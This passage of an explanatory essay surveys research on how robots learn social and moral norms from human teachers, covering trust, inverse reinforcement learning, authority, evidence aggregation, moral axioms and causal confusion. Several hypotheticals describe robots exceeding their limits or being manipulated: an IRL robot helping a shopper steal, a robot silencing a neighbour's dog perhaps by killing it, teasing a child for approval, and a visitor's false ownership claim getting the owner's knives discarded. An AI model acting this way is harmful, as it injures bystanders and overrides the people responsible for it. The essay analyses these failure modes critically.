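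This can make the robot unfairly suspicious. Suppose its only acquaintance has given it nine honest answers and told it one lie. If the memories differ only in whether the advice was honest, the gap $|I - H|$ is 2.85 for the lie and 0.32 for each honest answer. The robot would stop using its memories of the honest answers after about 63 time steps but would keep using its memory of the lie for about 570. If it met a stranger between those times and had formed no newer memories, it would expect to be tricked, even though 90 percent of the advice it had received was honest.

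The more serious limit is that the robot must be able to find out who was right. It can open the drawer to check for the bread knife, but that won't show it which way to hand the knife over. And a hostile visitor who had correctly answered fifty questions about drawers would have an expected reliability of 51/52, or 98 percent, when he first gave the robot harmful advice.

### Learning from the person on the receiving end

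A robot can also judge a teacher's action by its effect on someone else, without having to judge the teacher's honesty. *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents* (Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that watches two other agents. If one hits the other, an ordinary imitation learner would treat the blow as a demonstration, but the proposed robot would notice the victim's cry or pained face and learn not to hit.

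The mechanism comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how good it is to take action $a$ in situation $s$. Normally the agent updates the estimate after acting. Here the robot updates it after watching someone else act, using the victim's reaction as the result:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[V - Q(s,a)\big]$$

$V$ is the emotional value of the reaction and $\alpha$ sets how fast the robot learns. If the value of hitting starts at 0, a cry of pain counts as −1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the value of hitting falls to −0.5 after one blow and −0.75 after two. With behaviour cloning, each recorded blow would instead make the robot more likely to hit.

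Balkenius and colleagues cite a 1961 experiment in which children who had watched an adult attack a doll were more likely to attack it themselves. A doll can't show pain, so the children didn't see the kind of reaction the robot would rely on. They also cite a study in which infants of six and ten months watched one character push a climber up a hill and another push it down, and preferred the one that helped.

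The robot could use the same scene to judge the people in it. If it sees one person hit another, it has reason to expect the attacker to do so again and to be warier of them. How it should regard the victim is less clear. The researchers note that it might lower its opinion of the victim for being someone who gets hit, or raise it to compensate. They leave the choice open, but it matters a great deal because a robot that lowered its opinion would learn to look down on people who are bullied.

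To assign blame correctly, the robot also has to work out who caused the distress. If the child cries just after the owner enters the room, the owner may have done nothing. Balkenius and colleagues suggest that the robot could infer causes partly from movement, as people do when they watch simple shapes collide on a screen. To tell whether an action helped or hindered someone, it would also need to infer each person's goal by searching for the one that best explains their movements.

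All this is still a proposal. The researchers cite existing software that detects emotion in voices, faces and posture, but they report no robot that combines the parts. By contrast, Vinanzi and colleagues built their trust system and evaluated it on the sticker test.

In the kitchen, the method would often miss the danger it is supposed to catch, because most people who are offered a blade take it carefully and unharmed. Suppose 19 receivers say thank you, which counts as +0.5, and one gets cut, which counts as −1. The average reaction is +0.425, so the robot would learn that offering the blade is good. If a cut counted as −20, the average would be −0.525. The robot therefore needs someone to tell it how bad an injury is, or a way to read that from a face. It could also be misled by distress that comes from a good act. For example, if a child cries when the owner takes a knife away, the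 robot would learn to let children keep knives.

Balkenius and colleagues also acknowledge that a robot without language would struggle to learn why flying a flag upside down offends people. And because the robot would take its values from how people around it act and react, its morality would depend on where it spent its formative years. Such a robot could learn to act on what it thinks is right, but they distinguish this from doing what is actually right.

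### Inferring aims instead of copying actions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the form of reward learning that relies on watching what people do. According to the blog post *AI Ethics*, IRL is attractive because nobody has to write down every norm or tune a reward function by hand, and because the robot's estimate should improve as it sees more behaviour.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has been the most prominent advocate of using the method to build machines that do what people want. He argues that a robot can learn what a person is trying to achieve without copying how that person goes about it. A robot that watches the visitor might infer that he wants to get the knife out of his hands without being cut. It could then help him by bringing a tray, and never offer anyone a blade. The robot would have learned what the visitor wants from his selfish act without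 becoming selfish itself.

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, disagree that this is enough. They accept that the robot is meant to act in line with people's values, not to reproduce those values internally, but argue that an IRL robot will still learn bad conduct from bad examples.

They illustrate this with a simulated shop that sells a trinket for \$30. The trinket is worth \$60 to the shopper, so buying it leaves the shopper \$30 better off. Getting caught stealing it is as bad for the shopper as losing \$100. If the chance of being caught is $q$, stealing is worth $60 - 100q$ dollars on average, which is better than buying when $q$ is below 30 percent. In that case, a shopper who only maximises reward will steal, and a robot that infers the shopper's reward function and maximises it will steal too.

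IRL gives the robot a reward function for each person it watches, but somebody still has to decide whose reward functions it should act on and how to weigh them when they conflict. A robot that acted only on the shopper's would help the shopper steal. An advocate of IRL could fairly reply that the robot has no use for a trinket and was supposed to serve people, including the shopkeeper, but that requirement doesn't come from IRL.

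The critics' other arguments concern what a reward function can express. Standard IRL scores each action by the current situation, but the right action can depend on what happened earlier. A robot that sees a knife on the counter should hand it over if the owner has just asked for it and put it away if the owner has just finished with it, but the knife looks the same in both cases. Arnold and colleagues give an abstract example with three situations, where the right action in one depends on which of the other two came before, so any fixed rule for that situation is wrong half the time.

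*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) followed this with a simulated care robot. A sick person occasionally signalled that care was welcome or unwelcome, and the robot was supposed to follow the most recent signal. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) was given 30 correct demonstrations of 30 steps each. In all 500 trials, the resulting policy gave unwanted care or withheld wanted care in 30 to 70 percent of steps.

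However, this experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The robot could observe whether it had given care in the previous step, so it could have obeyed by repeating its last action until a new signal came. The program probably didn't find this strategy because it assigned rewards to situations rather than actions. In this simulation, the current situation didn't affect where an action led, so the same action always led to the best-scoring situation. The program could therefore do little better than always giving care or never giving it.

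Designers can also add the relevant history to what the robot observes, but Kasenberg and colleagues argue that they would have to know which history mattered, which is nearly the same as already knowing the norm. If designers added the entire history, the robot would never be in the same situation twice and couldn't generalise. The researchers concede that a neural network with memory might learn which history to keep, though it would be hard to inspect.

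Inspection matters to Arnold and colleagues because they want a robot to be able to account for itself. When people judge an action, they ask about the intention, the reasons, the norms that applied and what the person would have done otherwise. Arnold and colleagues argue that a robot relying on a reward function inferred from behaviour has few ways to answer such questions. They propose a hybrid in which the robot stores norms as explicit logical statements and pursues rewards only in ways that follow those norms as far as possible. People could then correct a norm by talking to the robot. In a later article, *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, Arnold and Scheutz argue that grasping what a norm is for takes common-sense inference as well as data.

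An explicit norm is easier to check than a neural network, which is an advantage in the kitchen. But a robot that infers its norms from behaviour can still learn bad norms from bad teachers. If everyone in a household handed knives over blade first, the robot would learn the explicit norm "offer the blade".

### Why behaviour cannot separate aims from errors

Russell's argument depends on the robot being able to work out what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the robot can't do this from behaviour alone, no matter how much it observes.

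They describe a person by two things: a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. Together these produce the person's policy:

$$\pi = p(R)$$

The robot sees only the person's policy, $\pi$. The theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce $\pi$. So every reward function is compatible with everything the person does.

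Suppose a child drops every wet cup. At least three explanations fit:

| What the child wants | How the child acts on it | How a helpful robot would respond |
|---|---|---|
| The cup whole | Clumsily, and wet cups slip | Steady the cup |
| The cup broken | Deftly, by letting go | Leave the child to it, or help |
| Nothing either way | By habit | Do nothing in particular |

All three explanations predict that the next wet cup will fall, so seeing it fall doesn't change the robot's belief about which one is right. If the robot started out 99 percent sure that the child wanted the cups whole, it will still be 99 percent sure after a thousand broken cups.

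It seems natural to watch what the child does with dry cups. If they arrive safely, the child presumably wanted the wet ones to arrive too. But a child who wanted every cup broken, and whose mistake was to keep hold of the dry ones, would behave in exactly the same way. That is a bizarre theory of the child, but no observation contradicts it. The general version reverses both parts of the description. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, then

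$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

The reversed child wants the opposite of everything the real child wants but always chooses the worst way to get it, so it acts just as the real child does in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that scientists' usual way of resolving this sort of ambiguity, choosing the simplest theory that fits, does not work here. They measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both parts takes only two extra minus signs, so in any reasonable programming language the reversed theory is about as simple as the original.

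Some other wrong theories are close to the simplest possible. One holds that the person is perfectly rational and wanted to do exactly what they did. Its reward function gives 1 to whatever action the person takes and 0 to everything else. A robot that maximised this would copy everything the person did, including what the visitor did with the blade. An IRL robot that preferred the simplest explanation could therefore end up imitating the person, even though IRL was supposed to replace imitation.

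A sensible account of a person, however, has to record which mistakes they make and how bad those mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this makes the account more complex than the degenerate theories, and they give arguments for this but no proof.

A robot that knows nothing about the child's aims can hedge by choosing at random, but this only halves its worst possible loss on average, and no other strategy can guarantee better. Suppose the right outcome for the cup is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. If the robot saves the cup and the child wanted it broken, the result is 2 points worse than it could have been. If the robot tosses a coin, the result is 1 point worse on average, whichever outcome the child wanted.

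### Assumptions that help

People judge each other's aims all the time and often agree, so they must be relying on something besides behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They don't think their result makes the problem hopeless, since a few modest assumptions might be enough to infer the rest from data.

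Most reward learning already assumes that people choose better options at least as often as worse ones, because the usual choice rule restricts the rationality parameter to zero or above. This rules out the reversed child, who would need a negative value. But it also leads the robot to conclude that the child who drops every wet cup wants wet cups broken, because the rule can't represent someone who reliably fails.

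In such cases, the robot needs a model of how people make mistakes. Researchers have built particular biases into these models, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. Another option is to study a person's mistakes on tasks where the aim is known. For example, the owner could promise the child a treat for every wet cup that arrives unbroken. If the child wants the treat and still drops the cups, the child is probably clumsy.

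Reactions can help too, if the robot assumes that people look upset when they get something they didn't want. Suppose a child shows dismay after 80 percent of accidents but after only 10 percent of deliberate drops, and that the robot initially considers the two equally likely. One look of dismay raises the probability of an accident to

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.1} \approx 89\%$$

The percentages have to come from outside the child's behaviour, and a hostile teacher could fake the dismay.

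Knowing how a person reached a decision might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker. She may have studied the cards and want to win, or she may think her opponent's confidence means he has the better hand and want to flatter him by losing. Her action is the same either way, but a robot that could follow her reasoning could tell which she wanted. It would first have to know what the signals in her brain stand for.

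A wrong assumption can be worse than none, because the robot may become confident of the wrong aim. In a series on value learning for the Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans warn that errors of this kind go well beyond the modelling of biases. Software can predict people's actions very accurately and still be wrong about the hidden quantities behind them, which are what matter here. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether a reward function is even the right thing to look for. It argues that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that some values may have no common scale. For example, the word "considerate" describes more of what makes a handover good than a ranking of knife angles does.

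The theorem is most worrying when the robot has no other evidence about the teacher's aims, and a household robot usually has some. Hardly anyone would believe that the child wants to break every cup and keeps failing with the dry ones. The visitor is a harder case because he could be callous or merely thoughtless, and both are common. But the robot may not need to decide which he is. If it knows that the people receiving knives don't want to be cut, that is reason enough to offer the handle.

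## Who is entitled to teach a robot its norms

Two people can agree that a robot should offer knives handle first and still disagree about who should get one. Suppose a child asks the robot for the bread knife. The robot's owner, the child's parent, has told it never to give the child a knife. A visitor tells it to go ahead, saying that children learn to use knives safely by using them with an adult nearby.

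The decision isn't the visitor's to make, because he isn't responsible for the child. This is true even if he trains cooks for a living, sincerely wants the child to learn, and is right.

Authority also varies with the subject. The owner can decide who uses the kitchen knives but can't authorise the robot to search the visitor's suitcase. The child may be entitled to stop the robot from throwing away a drawing. Nobody in the house is entitled to have the robot lock the visitor in the cellar. The robot therefore has to work out who has authority over what, and it needs a standard of appropriate behaviour that applies even to the people in charge.

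A robot also has to distinguish one person's wishes from norms, which are shared expectations about what people must, may or must not do in a context. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) proposes that people do this by treating norms as constraints that everyone in the same context shares. If all three people leave their shoes at the door, that is probably a house rule, but if only the visitor wants coffee at six, that is probably his own preference. A model built on this idea closely predicted how people inferred norms in two test scenarios.

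### Social acceptance as a need

Rolf, Crook and Steil propose that the robot should learn what is acceptable, and from whom, through its relationships. They treat social contact as one of the robot's needs, as a charged battery might be. If the robot's behavior drives people away, the penalty is the loss of contact. The robot also forms bonds, so it loses more when its owner turns away than when a stranger does, and it learns more from the owner's reactions.

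Rolf and Crook described much of the mechanism in *What if* (2016). The robot estimates how valuable each situation would be, based on self-regarding motives, such as avoiding damage and staying charged, and social motives, namely acceptance, empathy and obedience. It can then set its own goals by predicting which situation would be most valuable. A robot that has finished its chores might predict that a cake would please its owner, and bake one.

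The robot evaluates an instruction in the same way, as a candidate goal that it adopts only if the expected value is high enough. Obedience counts in favour of any instruction, but the reactions the robot expects from other people can outweigh it. This is supposed to let the robot distinguish "get cash from the bank" from "steal cash from the bank", even if its designers never expected it to leave the house.

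A simple way to write the social part of the value of an action $a$ is

$$V(a) = \sum_i b_i\, r_i(a)$$

where $b_i$ is the strength of the robot's bond with person $i$, and $r_i(a)$ is that person's expected reaction, from −1 for turning away to +1 for warm approval. Suppose the bonds are 0.6 with the owner, 0.3 with the child and 0.1 with the visitor. Handing the child the bread knife would please the child and the visitor and upset the owner, so its value is $0.3 + 0.1 - 0.6 = -0.2$, and the robot keeps the knife.

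But suppose the owner works long hours and the child plays with the robot every afternoon. If the bonds shift to 0.3 with the owner and 0.6 with the child, the value becomes $0.6 + 0.1 - 0.3 = +0.4$, and the child gets the knife. The bonds measure closeness, which is a poor guide to authority. Designers could fix the owner's bond at a high value, but then they, rather than the robot's relationships, would determine who has authority.

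### A household that rewards cruelty

Suppose the owner and the visitor laugh whenever the robot holds a toy out of the child's reach. With the original bonds, teasing the child has a value of $0.6 + 0.1 - 0.3 = +0.4$, so the robot learns to do it. Someone the robot has no bond with is even worse off, because their objections count for nothing. Rolf and Crook give a similar example, in which a robot notices that its owner is annoyed by a neighbour's barking dog and silences the dog, perhaps by killing it.

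A crowd can have the same effect even if the robot barely knows anyone in it. If twenty party guests with bonds of 0.05 each all laughed, they would add 1.0 to the value of teasing the child.

Rolf and Crook concede that their robot would share people's ethical flaws. They cite Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which participants gave what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. They argue that nobody has a universal and demonstrably complete set of ethical rules to use instead, so anyone who wants robots with human-like autonomy may have to accept human-like failures.

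A better reply relies on empathy, which they list among the social motives but which the calculation above omits. If the child's distress counts against an action whatever the bonds are, a penalty above 0.4 would stop the teasing at home. At the party it would have to exceed 1.4, unless designers limited how much an audience could contribute. This reply seems sound, but it gives up part of the original idea. The robot would refuse to tease the child because its designers had decided how much a child's distress matters, while social contact would still push it toward teasing.

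The comparison with people is also less persuasive for a kitchen robot. Someone who grows up in a cruel home may later meet kinder people, while a household robot may never meet anyone outside its household. It also has little need to invent its own goals. Rolf and Crook say they are discussing what would follow if someone built such machines, not recommending that anyone build them.

### Learning ownership from objections

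Ownership is a clearer guide than closeness in some disputes, because people can usually decide what happens to their own things. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes a system that learns ownership rules when people object. Each rule forbids an action under some condition, such as throwing away an object that belongs to somebody. The robot assumes it may do anything the rules don't forbid.

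A robot can learn several things from a single objection. If it reaches for a mug and someone says "Don't, that's Casey's!", it can learn that the mug is Casey's, that it must not pick the mug up, and that Casey's ownership is the reason. When people object without giving a reason, the robot looks for a condition that applies to the objects they protected but not to the ones they let it handle.

The robot can also reason from a rule to an owner. Suppose it already knows not to throw away people's belongings, and it thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a mug belongs to the owner and a 20 percent chance that it belongs to the visitor. If these chances are independent, the probability that the mug belongs to at least one of them is $1 - 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.52$. When someone stops the robot from throwing the mug away, Bayes' rule gives

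$$P(\text{owner's} \mid \text{objection}) = \frac{1 \times 0.4}{0.52} \approx 0.77$$

and 0.38 for the visitor. The two figures add up to more than 1 because people can share a mug. An objection could also mean that the robot's rules are wrong. The system looks for new rules only if more than 10 percent of what people have told it conflicts with the current ones, and otherwise revises its beliefs about who owns what.

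Tan and colleagues tested the system on 20 simulated blocks, 15 of which belonged to three people. When the robot knew the owners and had been told what it could do with half the blocks, the rules it learned were right 94.5 percent of the time. When it was unsure who the owners were and had been told about only a quarter of the blocks, they were right 76 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for assuming that everything was allowed. In another test, the robot had to throw away every block that the rules did not protect, and people corrected it as it went. It made about six mistakes, compared with 15 for a robot that could not learn.

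The researchers also demonstrated the system on Baxter, a two-armed robot. After the first user stopped it with "No Baxter, that's mine!", it refused a second user's request to throw away one of the first user's objects. But when the second user claimed to be the object's only owner, the robot threw it away. In the kitchen, the visitor could get the robot to throw away the owner's knives by claiming to own them. A robot could guard against this by weighing a new claim against earlier ones and considering how truthful the person has been, much as Vinanzi and colleagues' robot kept a record of each adviser.

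Even knowing exactly who owns what would not settle every dispute. If the visitor wants to lend his own paring knife to the child, an ownership rule would allow it, but the child's parent should decide.

### Combining what several people say

Suppose the robot asks both adults about the paring knife. The owner, half listening, says "I'd rather not", and the visitor says it should be fine. The robot needs a way to combine these answers that also records how much it still doesn't know. An ordinary probability of 50 percent that the loan is allowed could mean either that the robot has heard no answers or that it has heard many conflicting ones.

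Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence, distinguishes these cases. Each source divides a total weight of 1 among the possible answers, and can assign some of it to "open", meaning that the source doesn't help choose between them. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, combine the theory with deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to represent the norms a robot learns.

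Say that the owner's answer puts 0.6 on "forbidden" and leaves 0.4 open, while the visitor's puts 0.5 on "permitted" and leaves 0.5 open. The robot multiplies every part of one answer by every part of the other:

| | Visitor: permitted (0.5) | Visitor: open (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner: forbidden (0.6)** | contradiction, 0.30 | forbidden, 0.30 |
| **Owner: open (0.4)** | permitted, 0.20 | open, 0.20 |

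Dempster's rule discards the contradictory 0.30 and divides each remaining value by $1 - 0.30 = 0.70$. This gives 0.43 for forbidden, 0.29 for permitted and 0.29 still open (the figures add up to 1 before rounding).

The robot can then give a range for each answer. The lower end, called belief, is the weight that directly supports the answer. The upper end, called plausibility, adds the weight not assigned to either answer. "Forbidden" runs from 0.43 to 0.71 and "permitted" from 0.29 to 0.57. If nobody had said anything, both would run from 0 to 1. If the adults had contradicted each other firmly, with a weight of 0.9 each, both would run from 0.47 to 0.53. The robot should ask someone when the range is widest, but when the range is this narrow because the two adults disagree, asking them again is unlikely to help.

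*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) uses the theory in a program that learns norms from English sentences. The program interprets "you should" as making an action obligatory, "you may" as making it optional, and "you should not" as forbidding it. It keeps a separate record of how common an action is, because people often do things they think are wrong. Behaviour cloning cannot store the two separately, but a robot with both records could note that people in this house often offer the blade and still not conclude that they should.

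The program recognised all 100 test sentences that stated a norm or described how common something was, and mistook 4 of the 135 other sentences for such statements. It then answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. The questions were about sentences it had just read, so this is good evidence that it records what people tell it, but the researchers did not test whether the norms were worth having.

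The program also gives every source the same authority. In the researchers' example, a bus driver and a sign allow eating on the bus, two friends forbid it, and a stranger recommends it. The driver and the sign presumably represent the bus company, but the program gives each source a weight of 0.9 and ends up with about 0.48 for "optional", 0.48 for "impermissible" and 0.04 for "obligatory".

Repetition can also outweigh authority. If the owner forbids the loan once and the child says twice that it's allowed, the weights become 0.91 for permitted, 0.08 for forbidden and 0.01 open. The program accepts a norm when the midpoint of its range reaches 0.9. Here the midpoint is 0.913, so the child could override the owner by repeating the claim. Dempster's rule assumes that pieces of evidence are independent, but repeated statements from the same person are not.

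Designers could count each person once per question and give the child's word on knives less weight. They could also record who holds each norm, as Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) do in a formal study of conflicts between norms, so that the robot keeps the parent's view separate from everyone else's. These measures help once somebody has decided how much each person's word should count, which can't be worked out mathematically.

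### Moral axioms against hostile teaching

Olson and Forbus acknowledge that nothing in their program would stop it from learning undesirable norms, such as racial stereotypes or outdated ideas about gender. They argue that a program needs standards that don't depend on local custom if it is to criticise what it learns.

*Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (Olson and Forbus, 2023) adds such standards as five moral axioms, which the program keeps whatever anyone tells it. Four prohibit harming an agent, acting unfairly, restricting someone's freedom and restricting someone's access to resources. The fifth is an obligation to help.

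Suppose hundreds of people tell the program that kicking dogs is good. It deals with the claim as follows:

1. It sets up an imaginary case in which someone kicks a dog.
2. It uses its general knowledge to work out that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent is a way of harming it.
3. Since the axiom forbids all harm to agents, it concludes that kicking a dog is wrong.
4. It keeps this conclusion and ignores what people said. It would have gone along with them only if no axiom had applied.

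To test this, the researchers took 109 descriptions of bad behaviour from studies of moral development. Some described moral wrongs, such as hitting people, and others described breaches of convention, such as eating with one's fingers. They trained the program on an "Inverted World", where everyone approves of all these behaviours. The right response was to reject the reversed morals but adopt the reversed conventions.

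| Type of case | Right without axioms | Right with axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral, based on a prohibition | 0 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| Moral, based on the obligation to help | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Convention | 75 of 75 | 74 of 75 |

The program wrongly rejected only one convention, talking back to a teacher, which it classed as harm. It failed on the obligation because a duty to help doesn't require every specific way of helping, whereas a ban on harm covers every specific way of harming someone. It therefore couldn't infer from "help others" that it should help an injured person, and it accepted what the Inverted World taught instead.

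The test favoured the method because the researchers added missing moral concepts to the program's knowledge by hand and, where earlier studies disagreed about whether an act was a moral matter, chose the label that fitted their axioms. The program also answered questions in formal logic, whereas a robot would first have to recognise what was happening in front of its cameras.

The Inverted World also reversed only moral and conventional judgements about how people should behave, not the program's factual knowledge. A hostile visitor could get around the axioms without disputing them by convincing the robot that a knife was too blunt to cut. Even if the program had its facts right, someone would have to tell it that risking an injury counts as harm, because handing over a knife blade-first usually harms nobody.

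Axioms can also forbid too much. Taking a knife away from the child restricts the child's freedom and access to a resource, so the program might conclude that the robot must not do it. Olson and Forbus discuss a similar conflict, in which a surgeon must cut a patient to cure them. They welcome such contradictions as signs of real dilemmas and suggest resolving them by comparing degrees of harm. A robot would need to have that comparison ready before it encountered a child with a knife.

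### Community, principles or exemplars

If the standard comes from axioms, the question becomes whether whoever chose the axioms was entitled to set the robot's norms, rather than whether the people in the kitchen are. The main alternatives are to take the standard from the surrounding community or from people chosen for their good character.

One argument for letting a community teach a robot its norms is that the community's members have to live with the robot. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, argue that no human community can exist without norms, so robots that join one must conform to them. Rolf and Crook add that a built-in ethical system may reflect its designers' preferences more than those of the people it affects, especially when the robot ends up among groups the designers never considered. A community can also teach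 the robot conventions that nobody could predict from principles, including ones that vary by place.

The main objection is that communities can be wrong. A robot that takes its whole standard from the people around it has no basis for objecting when they are cruel to someone. Which community should count is also unclear, since the household, the neighbourhood and the country may disagree. Even people have to work out whom a norm covers. *Rational learners and parochial norms* investigated this by showing adults and children violations of an unfamiliar rule by members of unfamiliar groups. A robot would need to decide, for instance, whether its owner's rule about saying grace applies to a visitor.

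Olson (2022) argues in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* that a foundation of moral axioms makes a system less dependent on other people's judgements and lets it criticise the norms it learns. This matters most to someone who is outnumbered, like the teased child. Designers can also have the robot check each action against written prohibitions, whatever its teachers have taught it.

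But people have to write the principles, and their own views can end up in them. Olson and Forbus want their program to condemn suicide bombing even where a group considers it a duty, and few people would object. They also want it to treat a Brahmin belief that eating chicken after a funeral is morally wrong as a convention at most. Someone who holds that belief could fairly ask what authority two computer scientists have to decide that it isn't a moral matter.

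Principles also leave gaps. Robohub's *Beyond Asimov* warns that no simple, fixed set of rules will ensure ethical behaviour. Rolf and Crook explain that longer lists don't solve the problem, because the people writing them can't foresee every situation, and the more rules they add, the harder it is to keep them consistent. Short lists work badly when every available action hurts someone.

Moral exemplars, people whose conduct others have good reason to admire, could fill some of those gaps. A considerate nurse knows when to help a patient stand and when to let them try alone, even without being able to write down a rule for it. The axioms failed to supply this kind of judgement in six of the seven cases about helping. Kuipers (2016) outlines a moral architecture for robots in which people's actions, and the reasons they give for them, gradually shape the intuitions of others. An exemplar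 who explained each choice would give the robot more to generalise from than one who demonstrated silently.

Choosing exemplars for a robot to learn from is difficult because the chooser already needs a standard of good character. Admiration is not a reliable standard, since followers of a cruel leader admire him too. Exemplars can also have blind spots. For example, a nurse who is excellent with patients may have no special authority on how a family should raise its child.

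Combining these sources seems most sensible for a household robot. Prohibitions on serious harm can be fixed, since the evidence for axioms is strongest there and the axioms hardly interfered with learning conventions. Within those limits, the parent decides whether the child may use a knife, the household sets its own customs, and well-chosen exemplars show the robot how to be helpful. But if the owner tells the robot to withhold the child's dinner as a punishment, a ban on restricting access to resources would still conflict with a parent's authority over a child. How far that authority extends is a matter for the law in most countries, not for the robot's designers or the family.

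## Learning which behaviour fits which situation

A skilled, well-meaning teacher who is entitled to teach the robot can still give a lesson that causes harm in another situation. For example, a robot that sees its owner slide a knife blade first into a knife block might hand a knife to a child the same way. To use the lesson safely, the robot has to learn which features of the situation made the movement right.

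### Making context part of the lesson

The simplest way is to let the policy depend on the context $c$ as well as on everything else the robot senses:

$$\pi(a \mid s, c)$$

Suppose the robot has 50 recordings of knives going into the block blade first and 50 of the owner handing them to people handle first. If the policy's input doesn't include where the knife is going, the policy fits the data best by leading with the blade half the time, whether the knife is going to a person or the block. With the destination included, the policy can lead with the blade for the block and the handle for people.

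Designers can also put context into the reward function. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) proposes adjusting each feature of a situation to the context before scoring it. For example, being close to a stove should matter more when the stove is hot. In the simplest version, the reward is

$$R(s) = \sum_i \theta_i\, \phi'_i\big(\phi_i(s), s\big)$$

where $\phi_i$ measures a feature, $\phi'_i$ adjusts it to the context and $\theta_i$ is its weight. For knives, the feature could be 1 when the blade leads and 0 when it doesn't. The adjustment would leave it at 1 if a person is receiving the knife and reduce it to 0 for the block. With a weight of −10, the robot would lose 10 points for pointing a blade at a person and nothing for storing a knife.

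Both approaches fail if the robot can't perceive the feature that matters. They also fail if the robot can perceive the feature but learned from recordings in which the feature never varied, or varied only together with something else. A better camera may solve the perception problem, but it can't supply the variation missing from the recordings.

### Features the robot cannot perceive

Suppose the robot tracks the knife and the receiver's hand but not the receiver's age. When the robot reaches towards the child, the owner pushes its arm away. The robot can explain the push only with the features it tracks, so it might conclude that the owner wants knives held lower.

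*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) proposes that a robot should learn less from corrections it can't explain. For each correction, the robot estimates the rationality parameter $\beta$ from how well any of its possible reward functions explains what the person did. Suppose one reward function scores a push 1 point above leaving the arm alone, and another scores it 1 point below. The push is evidence for the first over the second by a factor of $e^{\beta}$. With $\beta = 3$ that is about 20 to 1, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it is only 1.1 to 1, so the robot's beliefs barely change. In the researchers' tests, this method greatly reduced unintended learning from irrelevant pushes and still let the robot learn from relevant ones.

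The method keeps the robot from learning a wrong lesson, but doesn't teach it that the child's age matters. It can also miss the problem. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), which extends the idea to demonstrations, acknowledges that a robot may explain an input fairly well with the wrong features and treat the remaining mismatch as noise. If the owner always pushed the arm downwards as well as away, "hold knives lower" would look like a good explanation.

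### Causal confusion

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, although braking causes the light and not the other way round. It predicts the recorded driver's actions well but drives badly. An identical network that can't see the dashboard drives well.

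More information can therefore make a policy worse, and a test on recordings not used in training may not reveal this, because the misleading pattern holds there too. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, cited by de Haan and colleagues, a network that also received the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one that didn't. When it drove in a realistic simulation, it covered about half the distance the other network did and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

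The knife block stands on the kitchen counter, and the owner happened to record every handover to a person at the table. The robot could learn "lead with the blade when putting a knife into a block" or "lead with the blade at the counter". Both rules fit all 100 recordings, but if the child asks for a knife at the counter, a robot following the second rule would offer the blade. A thousand more recordings of the same kind wouldn't help the robot choose between the rules.

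A few demonstrations of a different kind might help a robot learn which behaviour fits which situation. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained π0, a vision-language-action model, on a physical arm. In the training demonstrations, each of two camera positions was always paired with its own object and instruction. When the researchers swapped the pairings, the arm tended to do the task it had been trained on from that camera position, and it succeeded only 20 percent of the time. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions. Success on the swapped pairings rose to 75 percent, and the arm no longer confused the tasks. Artificially generated views from the other camera position raised success to 55 percent.

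Recordings need to vary the setting within each task, not just across tasks. In a simulated test, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position, and success in new combinations of task and position fell to zero. The household robot would learn more from recordings of the owner handing knives to people at the counter than from recordings of the usual handovers in more rooms, if each room still had only one kind of receiver.

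Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, found that VLAs often ignore instructions when the scene looks familiar. In simulated scenes where a model had learned one task, they asked it to do a different, feasible one. The best of the three main models, π0.5, did the new task 13.2 percent of the time and the old one 60.9 percent of the time. In one set of scenes, removing the object used in the old task doubled the models' average success, from 20 to 40 percent.

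Their remedy compares the action $a_{\text{cond}}$, which the model chooses with the instruction, with the action $a_{\text{uncond}}$, chosen from the images alone, and exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

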